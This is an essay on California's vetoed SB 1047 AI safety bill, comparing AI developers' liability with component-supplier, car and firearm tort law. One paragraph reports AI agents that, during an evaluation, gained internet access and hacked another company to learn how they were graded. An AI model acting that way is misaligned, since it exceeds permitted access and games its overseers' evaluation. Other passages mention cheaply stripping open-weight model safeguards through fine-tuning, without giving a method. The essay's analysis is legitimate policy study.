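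They accepted that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. They saw some use in testing models but wanted outsiders to lead it, because a developer that discovers its model can help hackers, and cannot prevent it, must then admit to releasing the model knowingly. They also wanted analysts to measure *marginal* risk, the danger that a model adds to what existing models and other tools make possible. They judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for fake intimate images of real people.

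Ng relied on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a property of models, but he left out the end of their essay, which is about responsibility. They wrote that, morally, developers should bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. They thought the law had no way to enforce this, and called fixing that "the great challenge of AI policy". In the meantime, they proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They reasoned that it is easier to recognize a malicious customer from hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives.

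Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions make sense at the model level and others at the level of the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted exceptions, so the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest and seems to be mainly about how many exceptions there are.

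Their later work changes the emphasis more than the thesis. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, still argues that the main defenses against misuse must lie "downstream" of the model, for example in email filters and in screening the purchases needed to make a biological weapon. It does not oppose training models to refuse, which can at least hinder casual wrongdoers. It also argues that regulators are right to focus on the use of AI rather than its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

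In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they objected to restrictions that burden "companies that build tools that could, in principle, be misused" instead of the people who misuse them. But they granted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They doubted that the benefit would last, because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. That November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, recommended a broad portfolio of defenses that includes work on the models themselves but centers on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This position is still some way from SB 1047, but it leaves more room for rules about models than Ng's letter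 did.

### When the maker of a part pays

American law already has a rule that covers Ng's motor manufacturer. Its standard statement is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement does not bind courts, but the California Supreme Court has treated this section as an accurate account of state law and quoted it in full in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016).

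The seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in only two cases. The first is when the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. The second is when the seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A company that sells a blender factory motors that aren't defective, and takes no part in designing the blender, is not liable when a badly designed lid flies off. The Restatement's official comment explains that the opposite rule would force the motor company to scrutinize other people's products and second-guess a business that is already responsible for them.

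In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California reached a similar result for products that people merely use together. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967, and nearly 40 years later developed a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued the companies that had sold the Navy the ship's valves and pumps at least 20 years before he came aboard. The asbestos he breathed came from insulation and replacement gaskets made by other firms.

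The court ruled for the valve and pump companies on both negligence and strict liability. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by another company's product unless its own product "contributed substantially to the harm" or it substantially helped create the harmful combination. The family argued that the companies could have foreseen the use of asbestos, but the court held that foreseeability alone does not create a duty. It feared that a broader rule would require match manufacturers to warn about dynamite. The companies also had no control over what the Navy bought, and the court thought they deserved little moral blame for not warning about other firms' products.

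The court distinguished an earlier case about power tools whose only purpose was to grind metal. A worker could sue the makers of those tools for failing to warn him about harmful dust, even though the dust came from the metal and the grinding discs, because the tools inevitably produced it when people used them as intended.

In 2016 the court limited the protection for suppliers. Flavio Ramos, who had worked in metal foundries for more than 30 years, alleged that fumes and dust from the metal, plaster, sand and limestone supplied to his employer had scarred his lungs. The suppliers invoked the component rule. The court unanimously held that the rule did not apply, because the alleged injury came from the materials themselves, used as the suppliers intended, rather than from a finished product. To hold the suppliers liable, Ramos still had to prove that the materials were defective or that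 the suppliers owed him a warning.

In *Webb v. Special Electric Company, Inc* (2016), the supplier had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, to the manufacturer Johns-Manville, and traces of it ended up in cement pipes. William Webb handled the pipes as a warehouseman and later developed cancer. A jury assigned 49 percent of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18 percent to the broker, and the court held that the evidence supported the verdict. The court explained that anyone who supplies a hazardous raw material has a duty to warn about it. A supplier can rely on an expert buyer to pass on the warning, but only if that reliance is reasonable, and if the material is extremely dangerous the supplier may first have to ask how the buyer warns its customers. Under the Restatement, by contrast, basic materials such as sand, gravel and kerosene "cannot be defectively designed".

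Calling a model a component therefore does not settle who is responsible for it, since asbestos can be a component too. The answer also depends on whether the model is more like sand or more like crocidolite, a hazardous form of asbestos.

All of these people were hurt by accident, so the cases are a limited guide to misuse. The component rule is fair partly because someone else, such as the blender company, has a duty to make the finished product safe and usually has the money to compensate victims. A terrorist who builds a weapon around a model is responsible for it but will take no precautions, and is unlikely to have $500 million to compensate victims. Warnings, the subject of *Webb*, also don't help when the customer wants something dangerous.

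### Models combined with other software

SB 1047 had its own rule for components, an exclusion for models combined with other software. In AGORA's copy of the final text, the exclusion applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do the harm. It may have been needed even though the bill already required material help, because the bill also counted such combinations as covered model derivatives. Without the exclusion, a large malware package containing a model might have counted as a derivative, and the model's developer might have had to answer for whatever the package did, however little the model had contributed.

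The exclusion resembles the test in *O'Neil* because both depend on how much the defendant's own product contributed. The exclusion is less favorable to suppliers than section 5 of the Restatement.

| Situation | Section 5 of the Restatement | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| A sound component adds nothing to the danger | Supplier not liable | Harm excluded |
| A sound component provides the dangerous ability, and its supplier had no part in the design | Supplier generally not liable | Harm counts if severe enough, but the developer is liable only if it breached its duties |
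| The supplier helped to design a harmful combination | Supplier liable if the combination was defective and the defect caused the harm | Harm counts if the model contributed materially; the developer's involvement is evidence of how careful it was |
| Someone uses the component on its own | Section does not apply | Exclusion does not apply |

The bill also required developers to consider combinations in advance. Their safety protocols had to describe how they tested for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included giving a model access to tools or data and building it into other software. This comes close to requiring developers to scrutinize other people's products, which the Restatement does not require of component sellers. But developers only had to take reasonable care, so they could have tested the most likely combinations, such as a model with a web browser and a program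 for running code, without knowing what each customer would build.

Suppose a gang writes ransomware that spreads through a power company's network and locks the computers that control the grid. The gang connects a covered model to the ransomware to translate the ransom demand and haggle with the victim. The blackout causes $700 million of damage. The model made the negotiations easier, but the ransomware would have spread and locked the same computers without it. The exclusion applies, and the developer is not held responsible for the blackout, even if it did nothing to stop its model from writing ransom demands.

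Now suppose the gang's program can scan the network but get no further. The gang connects it to the model, which reads the scan, finds a flaw in the company's equipment and writes code that exploits it. The program runs the code, and the damage is again $700 million. The program could not have caused this blackout without the model, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The developer could still argue that the gang might easily have downloaded the same code elsewhere. If that argument failed, the case would depend on whether the developer had tested for this ability and taken reasonable precautions. Under section 5, a seller who supplied a sound motor and had no part in designing the finished product would normally escape liability regardless of its precautions.

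Many real attacks would fall between these two. A model might let two people do in a week work that used to take ten people a month, and the bill left the courts to decide how much help is material.

### Models that need no assembler

A guided bomb may need a motor to move its fins, but any motor of roughly the right size will do, while a general model might supply the design for the bomb itself. A motor company that sent an engineer to help fit its motor into a dangerous machine could lose the protection of the component rule. A model that works out the design for its user provides much of the same help as the engineer. But the model's developer may not know about that help, and a court might hesitate to treat the model's answers as the developer's own participation.

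AI developers often supply the application as well as the model. A company that offers a chatbot on its website, for example, is selling the motor and the blender together. If someone asks the chatbot how to disable a water plant and gets a usable answer, no other manufacturer stands between the developer and the harm, just as none stood between the suppliers and Ramos. The cases differ because Ramos used the materials as the suppliers intended, while the saboteur misuses the chatbot. But one of California's tests for a defective design, as *Webb* describes it, covers "reasonably foreseeable" uses as well as intended ones.

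Sometimes the developer is also the user. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find out how the evaluation graded them. No outside firm had turned a harmless component into a harmful product. Motors do nothing comparable, so Ng's analogy offers little help with the bill's clause on autonomous crime.

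A developer can also find a model dangerous before customers build anything with it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) report in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the company said the model was good enough at finding and exploiting serious software flaws to justify this. The company may have been too cautious. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security experts thought the reaction overblown and doubted that such a model would immediately enable attacks criminals couldn't already carry out. Still, the two sides disagreed about how much danger a model added, which both could assess before anyone built an application with it.

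Ng's analogy is stronger when someone else builds on the model. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described an attack made up of innocent-looking steps, such as reading social media profiles and drafting messages, which only the attacker's own code joins together. The developer of a hosted model sees the requests but not that code, and the developer of an open-weight model sees neither. A developer is rather like the pump makers in *O'Neil*, who could not control what the Navy wrapped around their pumps. The court thought a duty to study every possible combination would have been excessive for the pump makers, and it would be just as excessive for developers.

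Even so, the makers of finished AI products often know less about them than the component rule assumes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter liability, argues in a model bill on product liability that only developers have real access to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, and that they routinely use contracts to shift liability to the businesses that build on their models. The point about access seems right for closed models. A small firm that rents a model for its customer service software cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The point is weaker for open-weight models, which other companies can at least test and modify as they like.

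Beatriz Botero Arcila applied the law on component suppliers to AI in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) and proposed that courts weigh factors including the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which precautions are most efficient, whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each party took part in the harm. If a model can give instructions for making a nerve agent, efficiency favors putting the duty on the developer, who can test the model once for everyone. If a medical app recommends the wrong dose, expertise and context may favor putting it on the app's maker. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, a federal court in Florida in May 2025 let claims proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of another company's chatbot.

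### Ng's objections and the final text

In his first letter, Ng criticized the "hazardous capability" designation, which the Assembly committee replaced in June. He complained that no developer could ensure that nobody would use its model to do more harm than the bill allowed. That complaint was much weaker after August, when reasonable care became the standard.

In a second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he criticized a later draft that already used the term "critical harm". He said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and more investment in safety research. But he objected that developers would have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and that lobbyists might capture the five-member board of the proposed Frontier Model Division. The August amendments removed both the perjury penalty and the division.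 He had also feared that the division would lower the computing threshold above which the law covered teams that fine-tune models. The final text gave that power to another state body, the Government Operations Agency, but kept a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million, so the agency could not have extended the law to the small teams he was worried about.

His complaints about vagueness still largely applied. Developers still had to assess each year what critical harms their models might reasonably cause, and he noted that even leading researchers were unsure about this. They also had to protect their models against misuse and unsafe modification in ways "appropriate in light of the risks", and a jury could still have decided years later that the precautions were not good enough.

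Ng's main objection, that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications, survived in full, and Newsom made a similar complaint in his veto message. The objection is persuasive for a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnosis, because the danger comes from how a particular business uses the model, and that business can correct it. It is much less persuasive for the weapons and cyberattacks on SB 1047's list, because the user may be a lone criminal whom no regulator is likely to find in time, and the developer may be one of the few companies able to prevent the attack.

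## Cars

Both opponents and supporters of SB 1047 compared AI models to cars. Anjney Midha (2024) did so in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published on June 19. He objected that developers would have to answer for misuse even by people who had modified their models, and compared this to holding carmakers liable for every accident that a driver causes in a modified car. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and wanted the law to target the people who misuse models.

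From the New World similarly argued just after the veto that a carmaker may be liable if a car malfunctions and kills its driver, but not if a customer uses the car to murder someone. The site likened the bill's treatment of modified models to punishing a carmaker because someone mounted a machine gun on a car and shot people.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, used cars to argue nearly the opposite. In Vox's *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature*, she wrote that if she built a car far more dangerous than other cars, released it without any safety testing, and people died as a result, she would probably have to pay damages and might face criminal penalties. (She contrasted the car with a search engine, which raises separate questions about information.)

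Midha and Piper could both be right, because they described different failures. In Piper's example, the carmaker skips the tests, and the car might kill a careful driver on an ordinary trip. The carmaker in Midha's example may have tested everything, but the owner misuses the car. Piper's example supports a duty to test, but it does not by itself show that the duty covers crimes committed with the car.

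In an interview published in July, Piper (2024) mentioned to Wiener that critics had compared the bill to making engine makers liable for car accidents. "And they are," Wiener replied, if something about the engine's design contributed to the crash and the maker was negligent. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks manufacturers are never liable for accidents, but it doesn't answer Midha, because Wiener's example involves a defective engine.

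### What carmakers answer for

For much of the twentieth century, American carmakers could argue that they owed nothing to people hurt in a crash that the car had not caused. *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court decision, did much to end that defense. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism into his head. He claimed that the car had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors replied that collisions are not an intended use of a car.

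The court ruled for Larsen on this point because collisions are a foreseeable part of driving, whether or not anyone intends them. A carmaker must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks to people in a crash, though it does not have to build a car that is accident-proof or can float. This duty, called crashworthiness, applies even if a drunk driver in the other car was entirely at fault. The drunk driver is then liable for the crash, and the carmaker for the additional injuries its design caused.

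The car analogy gives the bill's supporters some help. A carmaker can be responsible for its own contribution to the harm from a crash that someone else caused, and the phrase "materially enabled" also focuses on the contribution. But a crashworthy car protects people only once a crash happens, while SB 1047 was mostly meant to prevent misuse, which is closer to stopping a drunk person from driving.

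California's rules on defective designs are in one respect tougher than *Larsen*, because an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver's ankles were badly hurt when her Camaro's front wheel broke loose in a collision and pushed the floor into her feet. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favor and clarified when juries should use each of the state's two tests for a defective design:

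- **Consumer expectations:** A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Juries can use this test only where everyday experience is enough to answer the question, as with a car that explodes at a stoplight.
- **Risk and benefit:** A design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, considering how likely and serious the harm is and whether a safer design was feasible, at what cost and with what drawbacks.

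The court thought the second test suited Soule's car because ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a collision at a particular angle. Few people know how a model should behave under a clever attack, so if a court treated a model as a product, a jury would probably have to use the second test for AI too. Wiener told Piper that he had rejected strict liability, which he called the rule for most product liability. On this point, the bill would have been less strict with developers than California law already is with carmakers.

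The risk-benefit test and negligence both allow dangerous products that are worth having. Supporters of SB 1047 used driving to explain this. Almost nobody would die on the roads if everyone drove at 2 miles per hour, but reasonable care does not require that, because the benefits of driving at normal speeds far outweigh the harm from accidents. By the same reasoning, a developer could release a model with some remaining risk if removing it would cost too much and the model was useful enough.

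The example is also a good reply to the complaint that the bill demanded a guarantee. Midha had asked how a developer could "prove a negative", and NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), sent in August by the venture capital industry's trade association, objected that developers would have to certify a model as free of hazards even if someone removed all its protections. The example is less helpful for deciding what care a developer owes. People have more than a century of experience with the benefits of driving, and the government counts the deaths, roughly 40,000 a year in the United States, but nobody has comparable figures for a newly trained model.

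Carmakers must also meet federal safety standards for parts such as brakes, seat belts and fuel systems. Manufacturers certify that their cars comply and can sell them without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then buys some cars to check, investigates complaints and can order recalls. Similarly, SB 1047 would have had developers test their own models and send the state a statement of compliance, without waiting for permission. The main difference is that the federal standards specify exactly which crash test a car must pass, while SB 1047 did not specify the tests for AI models.

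Complying with the federal standards does not generally protect a carmaker from lawsuits, and a carmaker that fails to act on its own tests can face heavy damages. Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, hoped the bill would make AI companies less likely to ignore a danger the way Ford did with its Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and the company could have fixed it cheaply. After one such collision killed a woman and severely burned a 13-year-old passenger, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

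The Pinto case also shows why some companies might prefer not to test their products for dangers, as Narayanan and Kapoor feared AI developers would. SB 1047 would have required testing, so developers who avoided it would have violated the law.

### Cars that owners have modified

The law on cases like Midha's example is less favorable to manufacturers than he implied. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after sale and that the alteration caused the injury. How much this defense helps varies by state.

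Under California's standard jury instructions, modification of a product is a complete defense only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. A carmaker would have an excellent defense if an owner replaced the car's brakes with bicycle parts and hit a pedestrian. But if a manufacturer knows that thousands of owners fit larger tires to an off-road vehicle that already tips over too easily, an owner who rolls one on larger tires may still have a case, though the jury can assign part of the fault to whoever fitted them.

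New York's highest court took a different view in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A plastics factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and the machine crushed a teenage worker's hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible under a design claim when a third party destroyed a key safety feature, even if this was foreseeable. The court qualified the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder. It held that the manufacturer might still have had a duty to warn about the danger of removing the guard.

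Midha's position is close to the New York rule, and the molding machine is a better comparison for him than a car. The factory deliberately removed a safeguard so the machine would do something its manufacturer had designed it not to do, as people do when they fine-tune an open-weight model to stop it refusing requests. In California, where the bill was proposed, the first question would have been whether the developer could have foreseen the modification. It could hardly have failed to, since Brookings noted that determined people could remove the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Courts will have to consider a similar question about pistols that owners can easily convert to automatic fire.

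A warning like the one *Liriano* might have required would be useless here. It could help the grocer's employee because he wanted to avoid injuring his hand, but someone who removes a model's safeguards to build a weapon already knows what they are for.

From the New World's analogy of a machine gun mounted on a car is different because the dangerous part comes from outside. The concern was that people could add sensitive or even classified data to a model that had never contained it, at almost no cost. If the added data made the model dangerous and the developer's work contributed little, the harm should not have counted under the final text, for the reason Calvin gave about a criminal who could have built the model from scratch. Cases are harder when both contributions matter. A gun is more dangerous on a car than on a tripod because the car moves. Similarly, a small set of secret data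 may be of little use without a very capable model to train on it.

Federal law also puts duties on some people who modify cars. Repair shops and dealers may not knowingly disable required safety equipment, and a business that substantially alters a new car before its first sale must certify that the car still meets the standards. By contrast, most fine-tuners fell below SB 1047's thresholds and had no duties under the bill, although ordinary tort and criminal law still applied to them.

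### Stolen Hyundais and Kias

Carmakers rarely face claims over crimes that other people commit with their cars. The claims over stolen Hyundais and Kias are the main exception, and they are a closer parallel to the issue in the SB 1047 debate than any example its participants used.

An immobilizer is an electronic device that stops the engine from starting unless it recognizes a chip in the key. Canada has required immobilizers in new cars since 2007. The United States has not, but most manufacturers fitted them anyway. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, they were standard on 26 percent of Hyundai and Kia models in the 2015 model year, compared with 96 percent of other manufacturers' models. Thieves in Milwaukee found they could pull off the steering column cover, remove the ignition cylinder and turn what remained with the end of a USB cable. Videos of the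 method spread on TikTok and YouTube, and by the summer of 2022 teenagers in many cities were copying it.

In February 2023 NHTSA announced that Hyundai and Kia would offer free software for about 8.3 million cars, 3.8 million from Hyundai and 4.5 million from Kia. The software made the alarm sound for longer and required the key to be in the ignition to start the car. By then the agency knew of 14 crashes and eight deaths. The Highway Loss Data Institute found in 2024 that cars with the update had less than half the rate of theft claims of similar cars without it.

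Three groups of claimants went after the companies:

| Who | What they claimed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The companies had sold cars with a hidden defect that made them easy to steal | A settlement worth about $200 million, covering some 9 million cars, with up to $145 million for owners' losses; a federal judge gave final approval in October 2024 |
| Cities, including Seattle, Cleveland, Milwaukee and New York | Negligence and public nuisance, because the thefts had endangered residents and used up police time and public money | In November 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the main claims |
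| States | The companies had failed to equip their cars with adequate protection against theft | A settlement with 35 attorneys general in December 2025: free metal reinforcements for ignition cylinders, immobilizers in all future cars for the U.S. market, and up to $4.5 million for owners |

The cities' claims are the most relevant to AI, because the cities had not bought the cars and were complaining about what thieves did with them. Hyundai and Kia argued that their cars met every federal standard and that the thieves were to blame. When a group of state attorneys general asked for a recall in 2023, NHTSA gave the companies some support, replying that its theft standard did not require an immobilizer or address criminals breaking open the steering column.

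Judge James Selna, who was handling the federal cases together in California, nevertheless let the cities' negligence and nuisance claims continue. He found that the cities had plausibly alleged that the thefts, and the dangerous driving that followed, were a foreseeable result of leaving out the immobilizers, so the companies could not end the case simply by pointing out that someone else had committed the crimes. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish that the companies were negligent. The settlements do not establish negligence either, and they create no precedent.

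Older California decisions suggest why a judge might hesitate. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who left her key in her parked car owed no duty to a motorcyclist hit by the thief who took it. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the court reached the opposite result about a bulldozer left unlocked overnight on a mesa. Some young men who had been drinking started it, failed to stop it and jumped off. It traveled about a mile, injuring people and damaging property. The court thought the owner should have locked it because a runaway bulldozer was extremely dangerous and it was foreseeable that people would be tempted to meddle with it. Both machines were easy to start, but the owners' duties differed because the bulldozer could do far more damage.

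The bulldozer example weakens Midha's position that developers should have no liability. If the duty to guard against a stranger's crime grows with the damage the stranger could do, there is a strong case for applying it to the developer of a model that could materially enable mass casualties.

If someone deliberately drives a car into a crowd, victims have little prospect of a successful claim against its manufacturer, since any working car can be used this way. The Hyundai and Kia thefts differ because there was a specific precaution available. Most competitors had installed immobilizers, at modest cost and with almost no inconvenience to honest owners. SB 1047 would have directed courts to compare developers' safety protocols in a similar way. A company that released a model without training it to refuse requests for nerve agents, when all its competitors routinely included such training,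 would be in much the same position as Hyundai and Kia.

The comparison with Hyundai and Kia would be less damning if every developer trained its models to refuse and a stranger undid the training in 45 minutes. Immobilizers work partly because a thief has to defeat each car's separately, in the street, before anyone notices. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can do it at home and post the result for everyone else. Hyundai and Kia could also send out better software later, but that option is of little use to an open-weight developer if the people it worries about won't install the update.

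### The fine-tuning rule

Midha's complaint about modified models had more force before June. Brookings, which mostly defended the bill, agreed that the May 16 version had a real problem because it let one developer alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. Opponents feared that companies like Meta would stop releasing open-weight models. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Wiener promised to clarify that open-source developers would not be liable for substantially fine-tuned models.

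The proposal that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published for its June 18 hearing, the day before Midha's interview appeared, set the limit at 3×10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing power became the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less remained a derivative of the original. Wiener told Piper that the rule applied once someone made significant, or "more than minimal," changes. His description made the limit sound lower than it was. The limit was 30 percent of the computing power that made a model covered, and people can change a model's behavior drastically with a tiny fraction of that amount.

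In August the legislature added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning. Most commentators shared thezvi's understanding of the final rule, which was that the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tune that cost less than $10 million, and the fine-tuner was responsible for one that cost more and also passed the computing threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, and likewise said that people who fine-tuned with less than $10 million of computing had no obligations.

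The official text from the California Legislature differs slightly from this. Under section 22602(f)(3), a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, the clause excludes every fine-tune that costs $10 million or less, which is nearly all of them.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Usual reading | Literal wording |
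|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million, at or above the computing threshold | New covered model; the fine-tuner is the developer | The same |
| Over $10 million, below the computing threshold | Derivative; the original developer is responsible | The same |
| $10 million or less | Derivative; the original developer is responsible | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative under this clause |

The literal version makes little sense. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, and the clause would apply only to fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million. That range would shrink as computing became cheaper. Once 3×10^25 operations cost $10 million or less, no fine-tune could meet both conditions, which thezvi expected to happen by 2027. The $2.50 fine-tune that strips a model's safeguards would have fallen outside the clause from the start.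 Yet a separate clause, with no minimum cost, makes a copy a derivative if someone modifies it by means other than fine-tuning. Disabling the safeguards would therefore have produced a derivative if done by editing the model's parameters directly, but not if done with a little extra training.

It looks like a drafting mistake. The committee's June proposal defined fine-tuned derivatives by computing power alone. The cost phrase in the final text is almost identical to the one in the definition of a covered model, where "exceeds" is correct. Someone probably copied it into the definition of a derivative in August and forgot to reverse it. AGORA's copy has the same wording, so the error isn't a misprint in one edition.

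Lawyers had trouble with the definition too. The law firm Foley described fine-tuned derivatives as those below the computing threshold and mentioned no cost, which fits the text before August. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote that they had to be above the threshold and cost more than $10 million, but that is the test for a new covered model. In its August 2 letter, a16z argued that derivatives had no threshold, so anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. It was right that modifications other than fine-tuning had no threshold, but wrong about who would be subject to the law, because the bill's duties fell on the developer, and modifying a model cheaply did not make anyone a developer.

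A court might well have corrected the mistake. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the California Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in the state's definition of insanity because it concluded that the voters who approved the wording could not have intended its literal meaning. But a developer facing a penalty of $10 million or more would have argued that it was entitled to rely on the text as written.

A harm counted if a covered model materially enabled it, and the Attorney General could also have argued that releasing the original model materially enabled whatever people did with a cheap modification. The developer's safety protocol had to cover later fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards in any case. The literal wording would therefore have given developers an argument, though probably not immunity, and no court had to decide because the bill was vetoed.

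On the usual reading of the bill, Midha was right that an original developer could be responsible for a model that a stranger had modified. He was wrong about "every accident", because the bill required a critical harm, a material contribution from the original model and a breach of the developer's duties. Those conditions resemble California's approach to modified products, except that the bill considered how much was spent on the modification, where a court would consider whether it was foreseeable. If a company spent $9 million training the developer's model further on secret virology data, the developer could hardly have foreseen the result, but the modified model would still have counted as a derivative of the original. The developer's liability would then have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care.

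### What a carmaker knows

Cars are a good precedent for testing a product before release and anticipating predictable abuse, but a less useful one for estimating how much care is enough.

A car can do only limited damage. A truck driver killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, so a single vehicle can cause mass casualties, but it can be in only one place at a time and the attack ends when the driver is stopped. When a carmaker gets something wrong, the deaths usually come a few at a time, and the company and NHTSA can notice a pattern and recall the remaining cars. By February 2023, NHTSA had linked eight deaths to the Hyundai and Kia thefts, about one for every million affected cars. An AI developer might learn that its safeguards were inadequate from one attack that kills thousands. This favors more caution before release, but it also makes it harder to say in advance which precautions are justified.

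Safety standards for cars are also much older than those for AI. Engineers can crash a car into a barrier at a fixed speed, measure the forces on a dummy and repeat the test. The results reliably show what would happen to a person in a similar crash, because the physics does not change in response to safety features. AI developers must test against people who look for ways around safeguards, and a model that resists every known trick in March may fall to a new one in April. SB 1047 told developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from standard-setting bodies, but little such guidance existed in 2024. A carmaker that is unsure what reasonable care involves can at least start with the federal standards.

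States regulate drivers as well as cars. A driver needs a license and usually insurance, and the police can trace a car by its number plate. Midha could fairly say that this supports his preference for pursuing the people who misuse a product. But most AI users have no license, and the user of an open-weight model may leave no record with anyone. SB 1047 contained only partial substitutes. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, which would not have caught someone asking a chatbot about pathogens. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, could be traced back to the model, though this would have identified the model and not the person using it.

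## Firearms

Carmakers seldom face claims over crimes that others commit with their cars. Gun makers faced so many of these claims that Congress passed a law in 2005 to stop most of them. Comparing an AI model to a gun therefore means comparing it to a product with its own liability rules.

In the SB 1047 debate, comparisons to gun makers seem to have appeared mainly in comment threads. The clearest example in the press is Hildenbrand's column for Android Central, which also used MacBooks and hammers as analogies. He thought holding Google or Meta responsible for the misuse of AI was as foolish as holding Smith & Wesson responsible for what people do with guns. He objected to any law that holds the maker of a legal and beneficial product responsible for what users do with it.

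The exchange about chain saws and bazookas was in the comments on the February blog post that replied to Ball. The commenter who brought up chain saws also listed laser cutters and computer-controlled milling machines, which anyone can buy and which do whatever the user instructs. The commenter wrote that the manufacturer is not responsible if a user deliberately bypasses a safety switch on one of these machines. Another commenter answered with bazookas to show that the law has no single rule for all tools.

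Lawmakers restrict bazookas as a category, whether or not a particular manufacturer was careless, though federal law lets some private owners have one with government approval. SB 1047 would instead have made each developer find out how dangerous its own model was, with an auditor and the Attorney General checking.

Guns also came up in an online discussion where the user Th4tGuyII suggested that developers should be examining their models for weaknesses. Someone else complained that America shields gun makers from lawsuits, yet people wanted to sue AI companies because somebody might learn from a model how to make a bomb, which they could also learn from many other sources. Another participant imagined three warehouses, one full of firearms, one of hammers and one of tulips. Burglars rob them every night, and the owners say they don't know how to secure the buildings. The participant asked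 readers in how many of these cases somebody should do something. The example works because most people would expect more of the owner of the guns than of the owner of the tulips. One reply pointed out that warehouse owners want to keep their stock, while an AI company may lose nothing when somebody misuses its model.

A reader of the magazine The Argument, commenting on a later article about AI liability, drew the opposite lesson from gun makers' immunity. The reader thought the country had failed to regulate guns partly because manufacturers are hardly liable for anything, and did not want to repeat that mistake with AI.

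### The federal shield

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 prohibits most claims in federal or state court over the criminal or unlawful misuse of guns and ammunition. It protects manufacturers, sellers and their trade associations. The prohibition covers suits by governments as well as private victims, and claims for fines and penalties as well as damages. The act also required courts to immediately dismiss any such cases already pending.

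In the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, Congress said it wanted to protect gun companies from claims over harm "solely caused" by other people's crimes when the gun worked as intended, and to preserve citizens' access to guns for purposes such as hunting and self-defense. It also accused cities, states and private groups of using the courts to get around legislatures.

The act has six exceptions. It still allows:

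- claims by direct victims against a person convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a crime
- claims against a seller for breaking certain safety laws or for "negligent entrustment", which means supplying a gun to someone who the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously
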